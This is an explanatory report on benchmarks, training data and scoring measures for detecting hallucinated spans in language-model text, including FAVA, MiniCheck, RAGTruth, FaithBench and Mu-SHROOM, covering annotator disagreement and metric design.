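To find out which errors models make on their own, Mishra and colleagues built the FAVABench benchmark. They gave 200 requests for information to ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama2-Chat, which produced 600 responses. Twenty students marked the false or unsupported spans and labeled each with an error type, with two students per response. The paired students agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% of the time on the exact type.

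Depending on the model, 60% to 70% of responses contained at least one error. Entity errors made up 48.3% of all errors, contradictory sentences 18.1% and inventions 14.1%. Error types are spread much more evenly in the training data. The team says each type makes up about 15%, although its detailed count ranges from 14% to 21%. The table compares that count with the errors of the larger Llama2-Chat model.

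| Type | Inserted errors | Errors by Llama2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 21.2% | 55.7% |
| Relation | 19.9% | 2.8% |
| Contradictory sentence | 15.3% | 19.9% |
| Invented | 14.6% | 9.5% |
| Subjective | 14.1% | 5.8% |
| Unverifiable | 14.9% | 6.3% |

The natural mix of error types is less certain than these decimals suggest. A table in the paper's appendix lists unverifiable statements as 40.3% of the errors that people marked, and entity errors as only 28.4%. In every count, though, relation errors are no more than 5% of natural errors, while they make up a fifth of the inserted ones.

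This matters because a detector also learns how common each error type is. When some words could be either an entity error or a relation error, the odds depend on how well the words fit each type and how common each type is.

P(entity | w) / P(relation | w) = [P(w | entity) / P(w | relation)] × [P(entity) / P(relation)]

If the words fit both types equally well, only the last ratio matters. It is 21.2/19.9, or about 1.1, in the training data, but 55.7/2.8, or about 20, in Llama2-Chat 70B's errors. A detector that has learned the training mix would put the chance of a relation error at 48%, when the correct figure for Llama2-Chat 70B is about 5%.

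The high error rate in FAVA's training data may do more harm than the even mix of error types. The Wikipedia-based training passages are only a few sentences long and contain about three errors each, whereas 30% to 40% of the responses in FAVABench contained none. Huang and Lane found that trained detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data even on text with a different rate, so FAVA might flag too much.

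FAVA's results on ChatGPT's responses show some sign of this. Its precision for sentences with any error was 0.69 and its recall was 0.90. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of flagged sentences to sentences that contain errors, here 1.3, so FAVA flagged about 30% too many. But ChatGPT, when prompted to do the same job with retrieved passages, flagged nearly 90% too many without any such training, so over-flagging has other causes too.

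FAVA could also learn to rely too much on whether the supplied passages support a statement. In training, the original passage is always among the five supplied, so a statement that none of them supports is nearly always an error. In use, the search may miss the right page, and FAVA could then label a true statement invented or unverifiable. On ChatGPT's responses, its precision was only 0.10 for invented statements and 0.30 for unverifiable ones. Mishra and colleagues note that detecting these two types often requires searching many more than five documents.

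### How well FAVA finds errors

FAVA marks exact words, but the main test doesn't check which words it marks. For each sentence and each of the six error types, the test checks only whether the detector and the annotators agree that the sentence contains an error of that type. FAVA therefore gets full credit even if it marks different words than the annotators did, as long as the sentence and the type are right. The team chose this measure because people differ over where a span begins and ends.

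The table gives F1 scores on responses by two models. The "any error" columns ignore error type. FActScore, which splits text into claims and checks them against Wikipedia, appears only in those columns.

| Detector | By type, ChatGPT | By type, Llama2-Chat 70B | Any error, ChatGPT | Any error, Llama2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
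| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| FActScore | – | – | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| FAVA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

FAVA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on artificial errors, beat much larger models at finding natural ones. The comparison with GPT-4 favors FAVA, though, because the team saved money by not giving GPT-4 retrieved passages. The prompted models also had to learn the six error types from a description and two worked examples, while FAVA was trained on tens of thousands.

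FAVA's scores varied widely by error type. On ChatGPT's responses, it scored 0.71 for subjective statements but only 0.25 for relation errors and 0.17 for inventions. Training on many relation errors seems to have helped little, since ChatGPT without retrieval scored 0.29 on them. On Llama2-Chat 70B's responses, GPT-4 scored 0.60 on relation errors and FAVA scored 0.35. These errors are rare in natural text, so the scores are based on few sentences.

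In a stricter test, people judged each flag in 50 of FAVA's outputs. They found 55.7% of the flags correct, compared with 23.9% for ChatGPT with retrieval. FAVA's edits still improved biographies written by ChatGPT on balance, raising the share of supported claims, as measured by FActScore, from 66.7% to 70.0%. Edits by ChatGPT with retrieval lowered the share to 62.7%.

### Removing the evidence instead

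FactCC and FAVA both learn from true statements that a program or model has made false. The detector in *MiniCheck* (2024), which checks claims against a given document, also learns partly from synthetic examples, but in most of these the claim stays the same and the document no longer supports it.

For the claim that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the claim only in combination, such as "Marie Curie was born in the same city as her sister Bronisława" and "Bronisława was born in Warsaw". It then writes one document containing both pieces of information and another that leaves one out. In a separate check, GPT-4 confirms that only the first document supports the claim. For a claim that contains several facts, GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences for each, so that a document can support part of the claim but not all of it.

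In a second procedure, GPT-4 summarises part of a real document in one sentence. A program then deletes the sentences in that part one at a time, and after each deletion an automatic check determines which facts in the summary still have support.

With these methods, the same claim can appear with both labels, so a detector has to check the claim against the document. It can't rely on odd wording, as it might with FactCC's "Charlton coach Bordeaux". It also has to combine information from several sentences, which the team had identified as a weakness of earlier detectors.

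The two procedures produced only 14,000 examples, and the team added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset. The test used ten human-labelled datasets. Most of their claims came from recent language models, and nobody had inserted errors into them. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7% class-balanced accuracy, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Without the 14,000 synthetic examples, the same MiniCheck model scored 59.9%. Running the test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

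This is strong evidence that training on synthetic data can carry over to natural errors. The training worked despite mistakes in the labels. Three members of the team checked 80 examples by hand and found that about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

The team also trained a detector on a simpler set, for which GPT-4 summarised news articles and then inserted errors into the summaries. That detector did worse than chance on held-out two-sentence examples. The test favoured detectors trained to combine sentences, but the result shows that training on claims with inserted errors doesn't teach that skill.

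MiniCheck gives one verdict per sentence and doesn't mark which words are wrong. Deleting evidence can't easily produce those word-level labels, because it leaves the claim unchanged.

### The case for inserting errors

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) makes the most direct case for inserting errors into correct text. It introduces HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of correct and corrupted texts in English and Chinese. Qiu, Liu and colleagues argue that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and expensive to label. When an error is inserted, its location and correction are known. New examples are also easy to generate, which helps if models saw an older benchmark during training.

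FAVABench shows that annotation takes a lot of work. Each response took about ten minutes to annotate, and the two annotators still often disagreed about the type of error. Most responses contained at least one error, but they came from 2023 models. As models improve, annotators must read more correct text to find each error. But none of this shows that inserted errors resemble natural ones, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ.

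To make the inserted errors resemble those that models make naturally, the researchers first measured which kinds of entity models most often get wrong, and found that numbers and dates were especially prone to error. They used these results to define three error patterns: attributing a fact to the wrong person or thing, altering a number, and inventing a detail. Three large open models from different companies wrote the errors. All three models then scored each example, and the researchers kept only those for which every score was high enough.

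The errors come in three degrees of subtlety. An obvious error describes an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 as a Norwegian duo formed in 1985. A moderate error says an Indian actress works in Marathi television instead of Hindi television. A subtle error changes the year in which two people wrote a song from 1941 to 1942.

Two checks suggest that the text examples are sound. People inspected 100 examples in each language and judged about 98% of the alterations valid. Qiu and colleagues also measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. In Chinese, the corrupted and correct texts had almost identical perplexity, at 16.74 and 16.67. In English the figures were 12.14 and 11.05, a gap of 10%, so the errors there may leave slight clues in the wording. Some of that gap is expected, because false statements are often less predictable than true ones.

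Fourteen models then looked for the errors without web search. They could answer "uncertain" for half a point, and a model that always gave the same answer would get about 50%. On altered English texts about real subjects, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 84.9%, GPT-5.4 got 71.3%, and the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 53.8%. Marking the false words was harder, with a span-level F1 of 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.43 for GPT-5.4.

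Moderate errors were harder to notice than subtle ones. On average, models recognised 77% of the texts with moderate errors as faulty, compared with 82% for subtle errors and 88% for obvious ones. This may be because some of the subtle texts contain an invented detail as well as the small changes, which gives a detector more to find. The song example, for instance, also cites a magazine article that never existed.

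### Do inserted errors stand in for natural ones?

Qiu and colleagues tested this by running the same fourteen models on 400 texts from three earlier collections of natural errors. The linear correlation between the models' accuracy on inserted errors and on natural errors was 0.95 for English and 0.87 for Chinese. Inserted errors therefore seem good enough for ranking general-purpose models, at least when the models range from very weak to very strong.

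The benchmark also covers *agents*, models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as search engines. For agents, the correlation was only 0.17 for accuracy but 0.69 for F1.

Training on inserted errors was less successful. Qiu and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on 5,000 HaluCheck examples at a time. Both improved on new HaluCheck examples. On other datasets, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent tasks. The errors in the outside English test were written by a language model, so the training failed to carry over even from one set of artificial errors to another.

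The correlation is consistent with the training results. A general-purpose model with broad factual knowledge detects many kinds of error, so its rank changes little between tests. A small model in training can raise its score by learning patterns specific to the models that wrote the errors, which don't help it detect errors from other sources. This is one reason Belikova and Rykov treat a score as describing a detector and a benchmark together, rather than the detector alone.

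Training on inserted errors can still work in a narrow field. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a model insert errors into reviews of scientific papers, such as a complaint that a paper lacks a comparison it does contain. They built a detailed tree of error types and matched each error to a sentence where it would sound natural. General-purpose detectors did little better than chance at telling altered reviews from originals. A detector trained only on the inserted errors found every error that experts had marked in a set of real reviews. This shows high recall, but a detector can also raise recall by flagging more sentences.

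### Natural errors with labels from models

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that inserted errors follow a limited set of patterns and may not reflect how models behave. Their system, TokenHD, is still automated, but it uses mistakes that a model makes while solving mathematics problems, and other models write the labels.

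GPT-4o-mini writes two solutions to each problem. Four other models, called critics, then quote the parts they flag as wrong. Only 64% of these quotations matched the solution exactly, so another model corrects them, which raises the figure to 98%. A program can then convert the quotations into a label for every token.

The critics differ in ability, so TokenHD gives each one a weight. If critic k gives a token the score aₖ, the combined label is Σ wₖaₖ, where the weights wₖ add up to 1. The team chose the weights that minimized the mean squared error between the combined labels and labels from two stronger, more expensive models, GPT-5 and o3. The combined labels had an F1 of 0.78 against the stronger models' labels with these weights, and 0.60 with equal weights.

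Most tokens in a solution are correct, so a detector trained in the ordinary way learns to give low scores everywhere. TokenHD counters this with a weighted loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. For a token with label a and predicted score ŝ, the loss is

−[p · a · log ŝ + q · (1 − a) · log(1 − ŝ)]

Here p is the share of tokens in the solution labeled correct, and q is the share labeled wrong. If 5% of the tokens are labeled wrong, p is 0.95 and q is 0.05, so missing a wrong token counts 19 times as much as an equally bad mistake on a correct one. Since there are 19 times as many correct tokens, the two groups have equal influence overall.

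The smallest TokenHD detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached a token-level F1 of 0.64 on faulty solutions to a standard set of mathematics problems, up from 0.10 before training. Among the critics, the much larger QwQ-32B scored 0.55, and the best, o4-mini, scored 0.71. On correct solutions, the small detector left 95% of tokens unflagged.

Training on a model's own errors didn't remove the problem of transfer. The largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.65 on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics but 0.41 on Gemini 2.0 Flash's. It scored 0.49 and 0.41 on two sets of programming problems. With programming solutions and some of Gemini's mathematics added to the training data, the programming scores rose to 0.74 and 0.70, but the score on Gemini's mathematics barely changed.

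GPT-5 and o3 also supplied the labels for these tests, so the scores measure agreement with two other models. People who reviewed a sample of the mathematics and science labels rated them 4.63 out of 5 on average, though they had a language model to help them.

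## Errors marked by people (RAGTruth)

TokenHD gets its labels from models, so an error that all of those models miss is labeled as correct in the training data. The alternative is to pay people to mark the errors in model-written text. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for nearly 18,000 responses in *RAGTruth*, because they thought that errors produced on request could differ substantially from the ones models make without being asked to.

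RAGTruth is named after retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up documents relevant to a request and a language model writes an answer from them. For example, a chatbot may search the web before replying. The labels in RAGTruth therefore concern whether an answer is faithful to the documents the model received.

### Three tasks and six models

The team used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, along with Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, which are open models. Each model did three kinds of task:

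- **Question answering.** The model received one of 989 questions about daily life with three retrieved passages, and had to answer from the passages alone.
- **Summarisation.** The model summarised one of 943 news articles, about two thirds of them from CNN/Daily Mail and the rest more recent.
- **Text from structured data.** The model described one of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses listed on Yelp. It received a set of fields, such as whether the place takes reservations, and up to three customer reviews.

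RAGTruth contains 17,790 responses. The errors in them occurred naturally, since the prompts were plain and two of the three kinds told the model not to go beyond its source.

The annotators came from a professional vendor, had degrees in English, communications or a related field, and earned $25 an hour. They saw the source and all six responses on one page. Two people marked each response independently, and a third review followed if their marks differed considerably. The pairs agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. Errors turned up in 43% of responses, and two people who each marked that share at random would agree about 51% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement on responses is roughly 0.83, where 1 is perfect, which is far better than FactCC got from online workers.

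The annotators marked 14,289 spans in all. They found errors in 69% of the business descriptions, compared with about 30% of the responses for each of the other two tasks. By model, they found errors in 14% of GPT-4's responses and 66% of Mistral 7B's.

### The four labels

Each span has one of four labels. A *conflict* contradicts the source, while *baseless* information has no support in it. Either kind can be *evident* or *subtle*. The distinction between conflict and baseless information is close to the older one between intrinsic and extrinsic errors. The examples below are from the paper, slightly shortened.

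| Label | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The reservations field is "false" | The restaurant takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | It is a hassle to find a table because the place is always crowded | The restaurant is located in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless | The takeout field is "true" | Customers can enjoy takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless | Stir in onions, cheese, salt, pepper and bacon | Stir in cooked onions, cheese, salt, pepper and bacon |

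Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. The line between evident and subtle errors is less clear. One review praised a bar's "amazing happy hour", and a model wrote that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Niu and colleagues call this error subtle, though the invented hours are at least as definite as the invented delivery service.

Two rules about doubtful cases strongly affect the counts. One covers details that the source doesn't mention but that may well be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. The annotators marked these as errors with the extra tag "implicit_true". Such details make up 13% of all marked spans and 29% of those in question answering.

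The other rule concerns empty fields in the business data. If the WiFi field is empty, a model may write that the restaurant has no WiFi, when nobody has filled in the answer. RAGTruth counts this as evident baseless information and gives it its own tag. In the business descriptions, 209 of GPT-4's 354 errors are of this kind, compared with 69 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 384. The two models look about equally unreliable with these errors included, but without them GPT-4 has 145 errors and GPT-3.5 Turbo has 315. Anyone who disagrees with either rule can use the tags to drop the spans it covers.

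### Training a detector on the marks

Niu and colleagues set aside 450 inputs for testing, 150 from each task, and trained Llama 2 13B on the responses to the rest. The model received a source and a response, and learned to write out the words that annotators had marked. The table compares it with two larger OpenAI models that received instructions but no such training. Span scores measure character-level overlap with the annotators' marks.

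| Detector | Response precision | Response recall | Response F1 | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The instructed models flagged too much. On business descriptions, GPT-4 Turbo had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.64, about what a detector would get by flagging every response. The trained model was more selective but still missed half of the text it should have marked. It did worst on summaries, with a span F1 of 0.39, perhaps because only about 15% of the marked spans in RAGTruth come from summaries. All three models found evident errors more easily than subtle ones.

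Even a detector this imperfect can help choose between responses. When the team picked at random between responses by Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, 52.4% of the chosen responses contained errors. Taking the response with fewer flagged spans lowered this to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no flags lowered it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 inputs, probably the harder ones, without a response.

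LettuceDetect, another span detector, doesn't write anything out. It labels the tokens of the answer directly, in four steps.

1. The source, the question and the answer enter an *encoder*, a model of the same kind as FactCC's BERT, as one sequence. It produces a hidden state hᵢ for each token i, and because it reads everything together, the hidden state of a word in the answer also reflects the source.
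2. A small output layer turns each answer token's hidden state into a probability that the token is part of an error: pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · hᵢ + b))), where w and b are weights learned in training.
3. In training, the target is 1 for tokens inside a span that an annotator marked and 0 for the answer's other tokens. Tokens in the source and the question have no target.
4. In use, the detector flags every answer token whose probability exceeds a threshold, and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into one span.

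The sentence "The restaurant offers outdoor seating and takes reservations" contains an error if the restaurant doesn't take reservations. If "takes" scores 0.7, "reservations" scores 0.9 and every other word scores less than 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 yields the single span "takes reservations". If "takes" scores only 0.4, the span shrinks to "reservations". In a longer error, one score below the threshold in the middle would split the span in two.

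The later words of an error can be harder to detect than the first. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, recomputed the probabilities that RAGTruth's four open models had given to each possible next token in their responses. One of their measures was *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many candidates. Entropy separated the first token of a marked span from correct tokens with an AUC of nearly 0.8, but for later tokens in the span, the AUC was only slightly above 0.5. After the first wrong word, a model seems to write the rest of the error with little uncertainty. Half of the spans were longer than about six to eight tokens, so a detector that relied on the generating model's uncertainty would find the start of many errors but miss most of the rest. An encoder may avoid this weakness because it can compare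 the whole answer with the source.

LettuceDetect has a different limitation, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RT4CHART*. It highlights suspicious words but doesn't show which part of the source they conflict with, so an editor still has to look for it.

### Errors the annotators missed

All of these scores treat the annotators' marks as ground truth, an assumption that Snel and Oh list among their study's limitations. Later checks suggest that the marks are far from complete. For RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the responses, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then had two team members re-annotate all 2,675 of RAGTruth's test responses, and report "1.68× more hallucination cases" than in the original labels.

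The tenfold increase probably overstates the problem for RAGTruth as a whole. The 408 responses originally had 0.21 marked spans each on average, compared with 0.80 across the collection, so the reviewers started with responses that had unusually few marked errors. The smaller increase in the wider check is consistent with this. Some of the new marks may also reflect a stricter reading of the same rules. For example, whether "cooked onions" is an error in a recipe that just says "onions" depends on how literal the reader is.

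Still, the original annotators agreed with each other on most spans, and it may seem odd that they could have missed so much. Agreement would be good evidence of completeness if the two people in each pair missed errors independently. Suppose each finds a share r of the errors. Both then find r² of them, and at least one finds 1 − (1 − r)², so the share of marked errors that both mark is

r² / (1 − (1 − r)²) = r / (2 − r)

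If the 78.8% agreement on spans is this share, r is about 0.88, and the two annotators together miss only (1 − 0.88)², or about 1.4%, of the errors. The re-annotations found many times more missed errors than that, so the annotators must have tended to overlook the same errors or to judge the same things acceptable. RAGTruth's third review couldn't help with these cases, because it covered only those where the first two annotators disagreed.

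Missing labels distort a detector's score because a correct flag on an unmarked error counts as a false alarm. A perfect detector that marked all 865 spans in the RAGTruth++ responses, scored by number of spans against the original 86, would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent false alarms on RAGTruth may therefore have been real errors. The trained Llama model had an advantage because it learned from the same annotators who labelled the test and could pick up their habits, including which errors they tended to leave unmarked. Some of its large lead over GPT-4 Turbo is probably real, but the original labels can't show how much.

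Yu and colleagues wanted better labels to test their detector, RT4CHART. It has a language model split an answer into claims and check each claim against short, overlapping stretches of the source. It then checks the claims again against the whole source, since the evidence may be scattered. In their example, an answer states that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. One sentence of the source gives the length of the extension, another limits it to the free trial, and a third limits it to new users who have verified their identity. No short stretch contains all three, so the claim appears baseless until the second check shows that it is correct. RT4CHART reports each claim as supported, contradicted or baseless, and quotes the relevant sentences for the first two.

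On RAGTruth++, the detector reached a response-level F1 of 0.78, while the best detector it was compared with got 0.42. The gap was smaller on the team's own labels, at 0.85 against 0.72. Locating the exact words that were wrong was harder, with a span-level F1 of 0.48 on the team's labels. The team both designed the detector and made those labels, so both may reflect the same view of what counts as an error.

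### Summaries on which detectors disagree

Annotators spend much of their time on text that any detector could judge. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by choosing summaries on which detectors disagreed. They started from a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which has many models summarise the same passages. Some of the passages are deliberately confusing, for example by combining facts about two people in the same profession. Five detectors judged summaries by ten models, and the team kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing garbled passages, they had 660 summaries of 66 passages.

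Most of the eleven annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. They graded each doubtful span on a scale that allows for disagreement and for harmless additions:

- *Questionable*: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
- *Benign*: it is clearly a hallucination, but common knowledge or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- *Unwanted*: it is clearly a hallucination and isn't benign. It either contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither in the passage nor true.

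How the models compare depends on which grades are counted. The table shows, for three of the ten models, the share of summaries with at least one span in those grades.

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Any grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of the ten models on unwanted hallucinations but ties for seventh when every grade of hallucination is counted, because it often added benign material. With the same change, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo moves from second to first. The percentages apply only to these difficult summaries, and all of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

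Detectors did little better than chance on FaithBench. With unwanted and questionable spans both counted as errors, GPT-4 Turbo did best, with a class-balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-4o got 56%. The scores are low partly because of how the team chose the summaries. When five detectors split three to two, at least two of them are wrong, so their average accuracy on that summary can't exceed 60%. But the summaries were also hard for the three MiniCheck models, which weren't used in the selection. They scored only 50% to 55%, although the best of them had averaged about 75% on its own team's tests.

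They were also hard for the specialists. In some batches, first-round agreement was no better than chance. In a second round, the annotators discussed their differences and could keep their original verdicts if they felt confident. Agreement then rose to 0.75 for telling unwanted hallucinations from fully consistent summaries. It was 0.58 when the questionable grade was included and benign spans counted as consistent. These figures measure agreement on whether a summary contains an error, not on where the error begins and ends.

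### Why people miss errors

Errors are hard to mark partly because annotators have so much to read. A page of RAGTruth had a source of about 380 words on average and six responses of about 130 words each. An annotator can confirm a conflict by finding one sentence that contradicts the response, but has to check the whole source to confirm that a detail is baseless. Recent models also reword their sources so thoroughly that searching for the same words often fails. Bao and colleagues built a tool that highlights the sentences in a passage closest in meaning to a selected part of the summary, but experts using it still missed errors in the first round.

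Subtle wording makes this worse. "Disqualified" fits naturally in a sentence about trademarks, and an annotator has to check the source closely to see that the law said "disparaging". Background knowledge can mislead as well as help. A reader who knows that onions in mashed potato are usually cooked may not notice that the recipe never said so. An annotator without the relevant knowledge may be unable to judge at all. In a trial run, Bao and colleagues found that their annotators struggled with European sports terminology, so they removed those passages.

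A confident, friendly style can also make readers less critical. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. People trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving them a way to verify the answers made them more sceptical. The effect may be weaker on annotators, who know they are looking for errors, but they read the same kind of polished prose for hours.

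More time and more readers would catch more errors, but the cost rises quickly. FAVABench's annotators needed about ten minutes per response. At that speed, having two people read each of RAGTruth's 17,790 responses would take 5,930 hours and cost about $148,000 at RAGTruth's rate of pay. RAGTruth's annotators may have been faster, since six responses shared each source. Even at a quarter of that price, their annotations would have cost about twelve times as much as FAVA's generated examples.

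## Where a false span begins and ends (Mu-SHROOM)

More annotators catch more errors, but they also bring more opinions about where each error begins and ends. Most datasets merge these opinions into one set of marks. Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual hallucination detection competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), kept the separate marks as well.

The organisers collected answers from 38 language models in 14 languages, including Arabic, Basque, Chinese, English and Hindi. Between 3 and 12 people marked the errors in each answer. The test set has 1,902 answers, with around 150 in most languages and around 100 in Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi. Competitors had only 499 labelled answers for developing their systems, which was too few for most of the usual ways of training a detector unless they found labels elsewhere.

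Each answer has two kinds of label. A character's *soft label* is the share of annotators who marked it. The *hard spans* consist of the characters that more than half of them marked.

### Why one error can have several boundaries

Under the guidelines, annotators were to mark the fewest characters that would have to change to make the answer correct. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) had used a similar rule for faithfulness, with three annotators per response, and counted a token as an error if at least two had marked it. Chance-corrected agreement was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.55, even on whether a response contained any error.

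Asking for the minimum span doesn't always settle which words to mark, because many errors have more than one repair. The Curie sentence says that she "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903 with her husband". Changing "Chemistry" to "Physics" makes this true, and so does changing "1903 with her husband" to "1911". These two spans don't overlap. Under the minimum rule, the annotator should mark "Chemistry", which has 9 characters against 21, but an annotator who thinks of the 1911 prize first may never look for a shorter repair.

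The question can also change which words count as the error. If someone had asked when Curie won the chemistry prize, "Chemistry" would just repeat the question, and the natural words to mark would be the year and the mention of her husband.

In other disagreements, people find the same error but mark different amounts of text. For the wrong birth year, one person might mark "1869", another "in 1869", and a third just the "9" that should be a 7.

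### Overlap and correlation

Mu-SHROOM scores systems in two ways. The first is intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters in both the system's marked spans and the hard spans, divided by the number in either.

The second is the Spearman correlation between the system's score for each character and the share of annotators who marked it. It replaces both lists of numbers with their ranks, then measures how closely the ranks move together:

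ρ = cov(R(s), R(a)) / (σ(R(s)) σ(R(a)))

Here s is the system's scores, a is the annotators' shares, R converts numbers to ranks, cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. ρ depends only on the order of the scores. It is 1 when the system ranks the characters in the same order as the annotators, and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

Suppose five people annotate the phrase about Curie's prize. Three mark "Chemistry", one marks "1903 with her husband", and one marks everything from "Chemistry" to "husband". The share of annotators who marked each part is 0.8 for "Chemistry", 0.4 for "1903 with her husband", 0.2 for the "in" between them, and 0 for the rest. Only "Chemistry" has a majority. The table shows scores for three systems on the 57 characters of the phrase. Each system gives 1 to the characters it marks and 0 to the others.

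| Words marked | IoU | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1903 with her husband | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Chemistry in 1903 with her husband | 0.26 | 0.91 |

The second system made a defensible choice but scores zero for overlap. The third has the best correlation because it marks everything that any annotator marked. A system that submits graded scores as well as marks can do well on both measures by marking only "Chemistry" and giving the other doubtful words intermediate scores.

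### Systems that imitate a group of annotators

Two of the leading teams built their systems to resemble the annotation process. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) describes a system in which one language model extracts suspicious spans and three others vote on whether each is an error. The system then uses approximate string matching to find the spans in the answer, since models often misquote slightly. It came first in Arabic and Basque, second in German, Swedish and Finnish, and third in Czech, Farsi and French.

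The Central China Normal University team, which won in Hindi, used several models as annotators, each with a different role and prompt. Each model drew on outside information as well as its own knowledge, and a small experiment indicated that the outside information was important (*CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025).

This is a sensible way to compete, because the labels also come from a vote. But a system built this way partly predicts what annotators will mark, which isn't quite the same as finding what is false. If most annotators miss an error, a system that flags it loses points.

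A later competition extended the task to models that process images as well as text. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) lists 27 teams, which made 623 submissions in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Some teams trained detectors directly on graded labels. One of these detectors reads only the model's output, so it can't compare a statement with the image and has to rely on which kinds of wording tend to be wrong.

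### Scoring one annotator against the others

The organisers kept each person's marks, so researchers can measure how much people disagree and how much the choice of score matters. Belikova and Rykov did so for 154 English answers with 1,665 sets of marks, or nearly 11 per answer. They compared each answer's annotators in pairs, excluding pairs that agreed exactly or in which someone had marked nothing. Of the remaining 6,280 pairs, 1,403 (22.3%) were nested, meaning that both people marked the same number of spans but one person's marks lay inside the other's.

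They then treated one annotator at a time as a detector. The reference was either the characters marked by a majority of the other annotators or the *union*, every character that at least one of them marked. The table shows average scores on five of the six measures they compared. In the last column, the "detector" marks a single character in each reference span.

| Measure | Against majority | Against union | One character per span |
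|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.014 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

Exact-span F1 gives credit only if both ends of a span match. It is low against the majority and close to zero against the union, since few people mark as much text as ten others combined. DetEval-1D, which comes from research on finding text in photographs, is more lenient. A simple match requires the marks to cover at least 80% of the reference span and at least 40% of the marked text to lie inside it. Most short marks inside a long reference span still fail this test.

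A typical English annotator overlapped only moderately with the majority of the others, with a character IoU of 0.561, so a detector that scores around 0.56 on these answers isn't necessarily worse than a person. Detectors can even score higher than individual annotators, because taking a majority reduces the effect of personal habits.

### Span Coverage F1

The last measure in the table is one that Belikova and Rykov propose for nested marks. It counts a predicted span as correct if it lies entirely inside a reference span, however much of the reference it leaves out. With P as the set of predicted spans and G as the set of reference spans, the calculation is

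P_cov = (number of spans in P that lie inside some span in G) / |P|

R_cov = (number of spans in G that contain some span in P) / |G|

Span Coverage F1 = 2 × P_cov × R_cov / (P_cov + R_cov)

The imagined detector from the start of this report marked "1869" and "in Chemistry in 1903" in the Curie sentence, where the reference spans were "1869", "Chemistry" and "read poetry at breakfast". Its first span lies inside a reference span, but the second extends beyond one. P_cov is therefore 1/2, R_cov is 1/3, and the score is 0.40. If the detector had marked just "Chemistry" instead of "in Chemistry in 1903", P_cov would be 1, R_cov would be 2/3, and the score would be 0.80.

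The measure deliberately gives full credit to a mark that is too short and none to a mark that is one character too long, which makes it easy to exploit. A detector that marked only the "1" of "1869", the "C" of "Chemistry" and the "r" of "read" would get a perfect score, but an editor would have little idea what to correct. On the real data, marking one character per span covered just 3.1% of the reference text on average. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting the measure together with character F1 or IoU.

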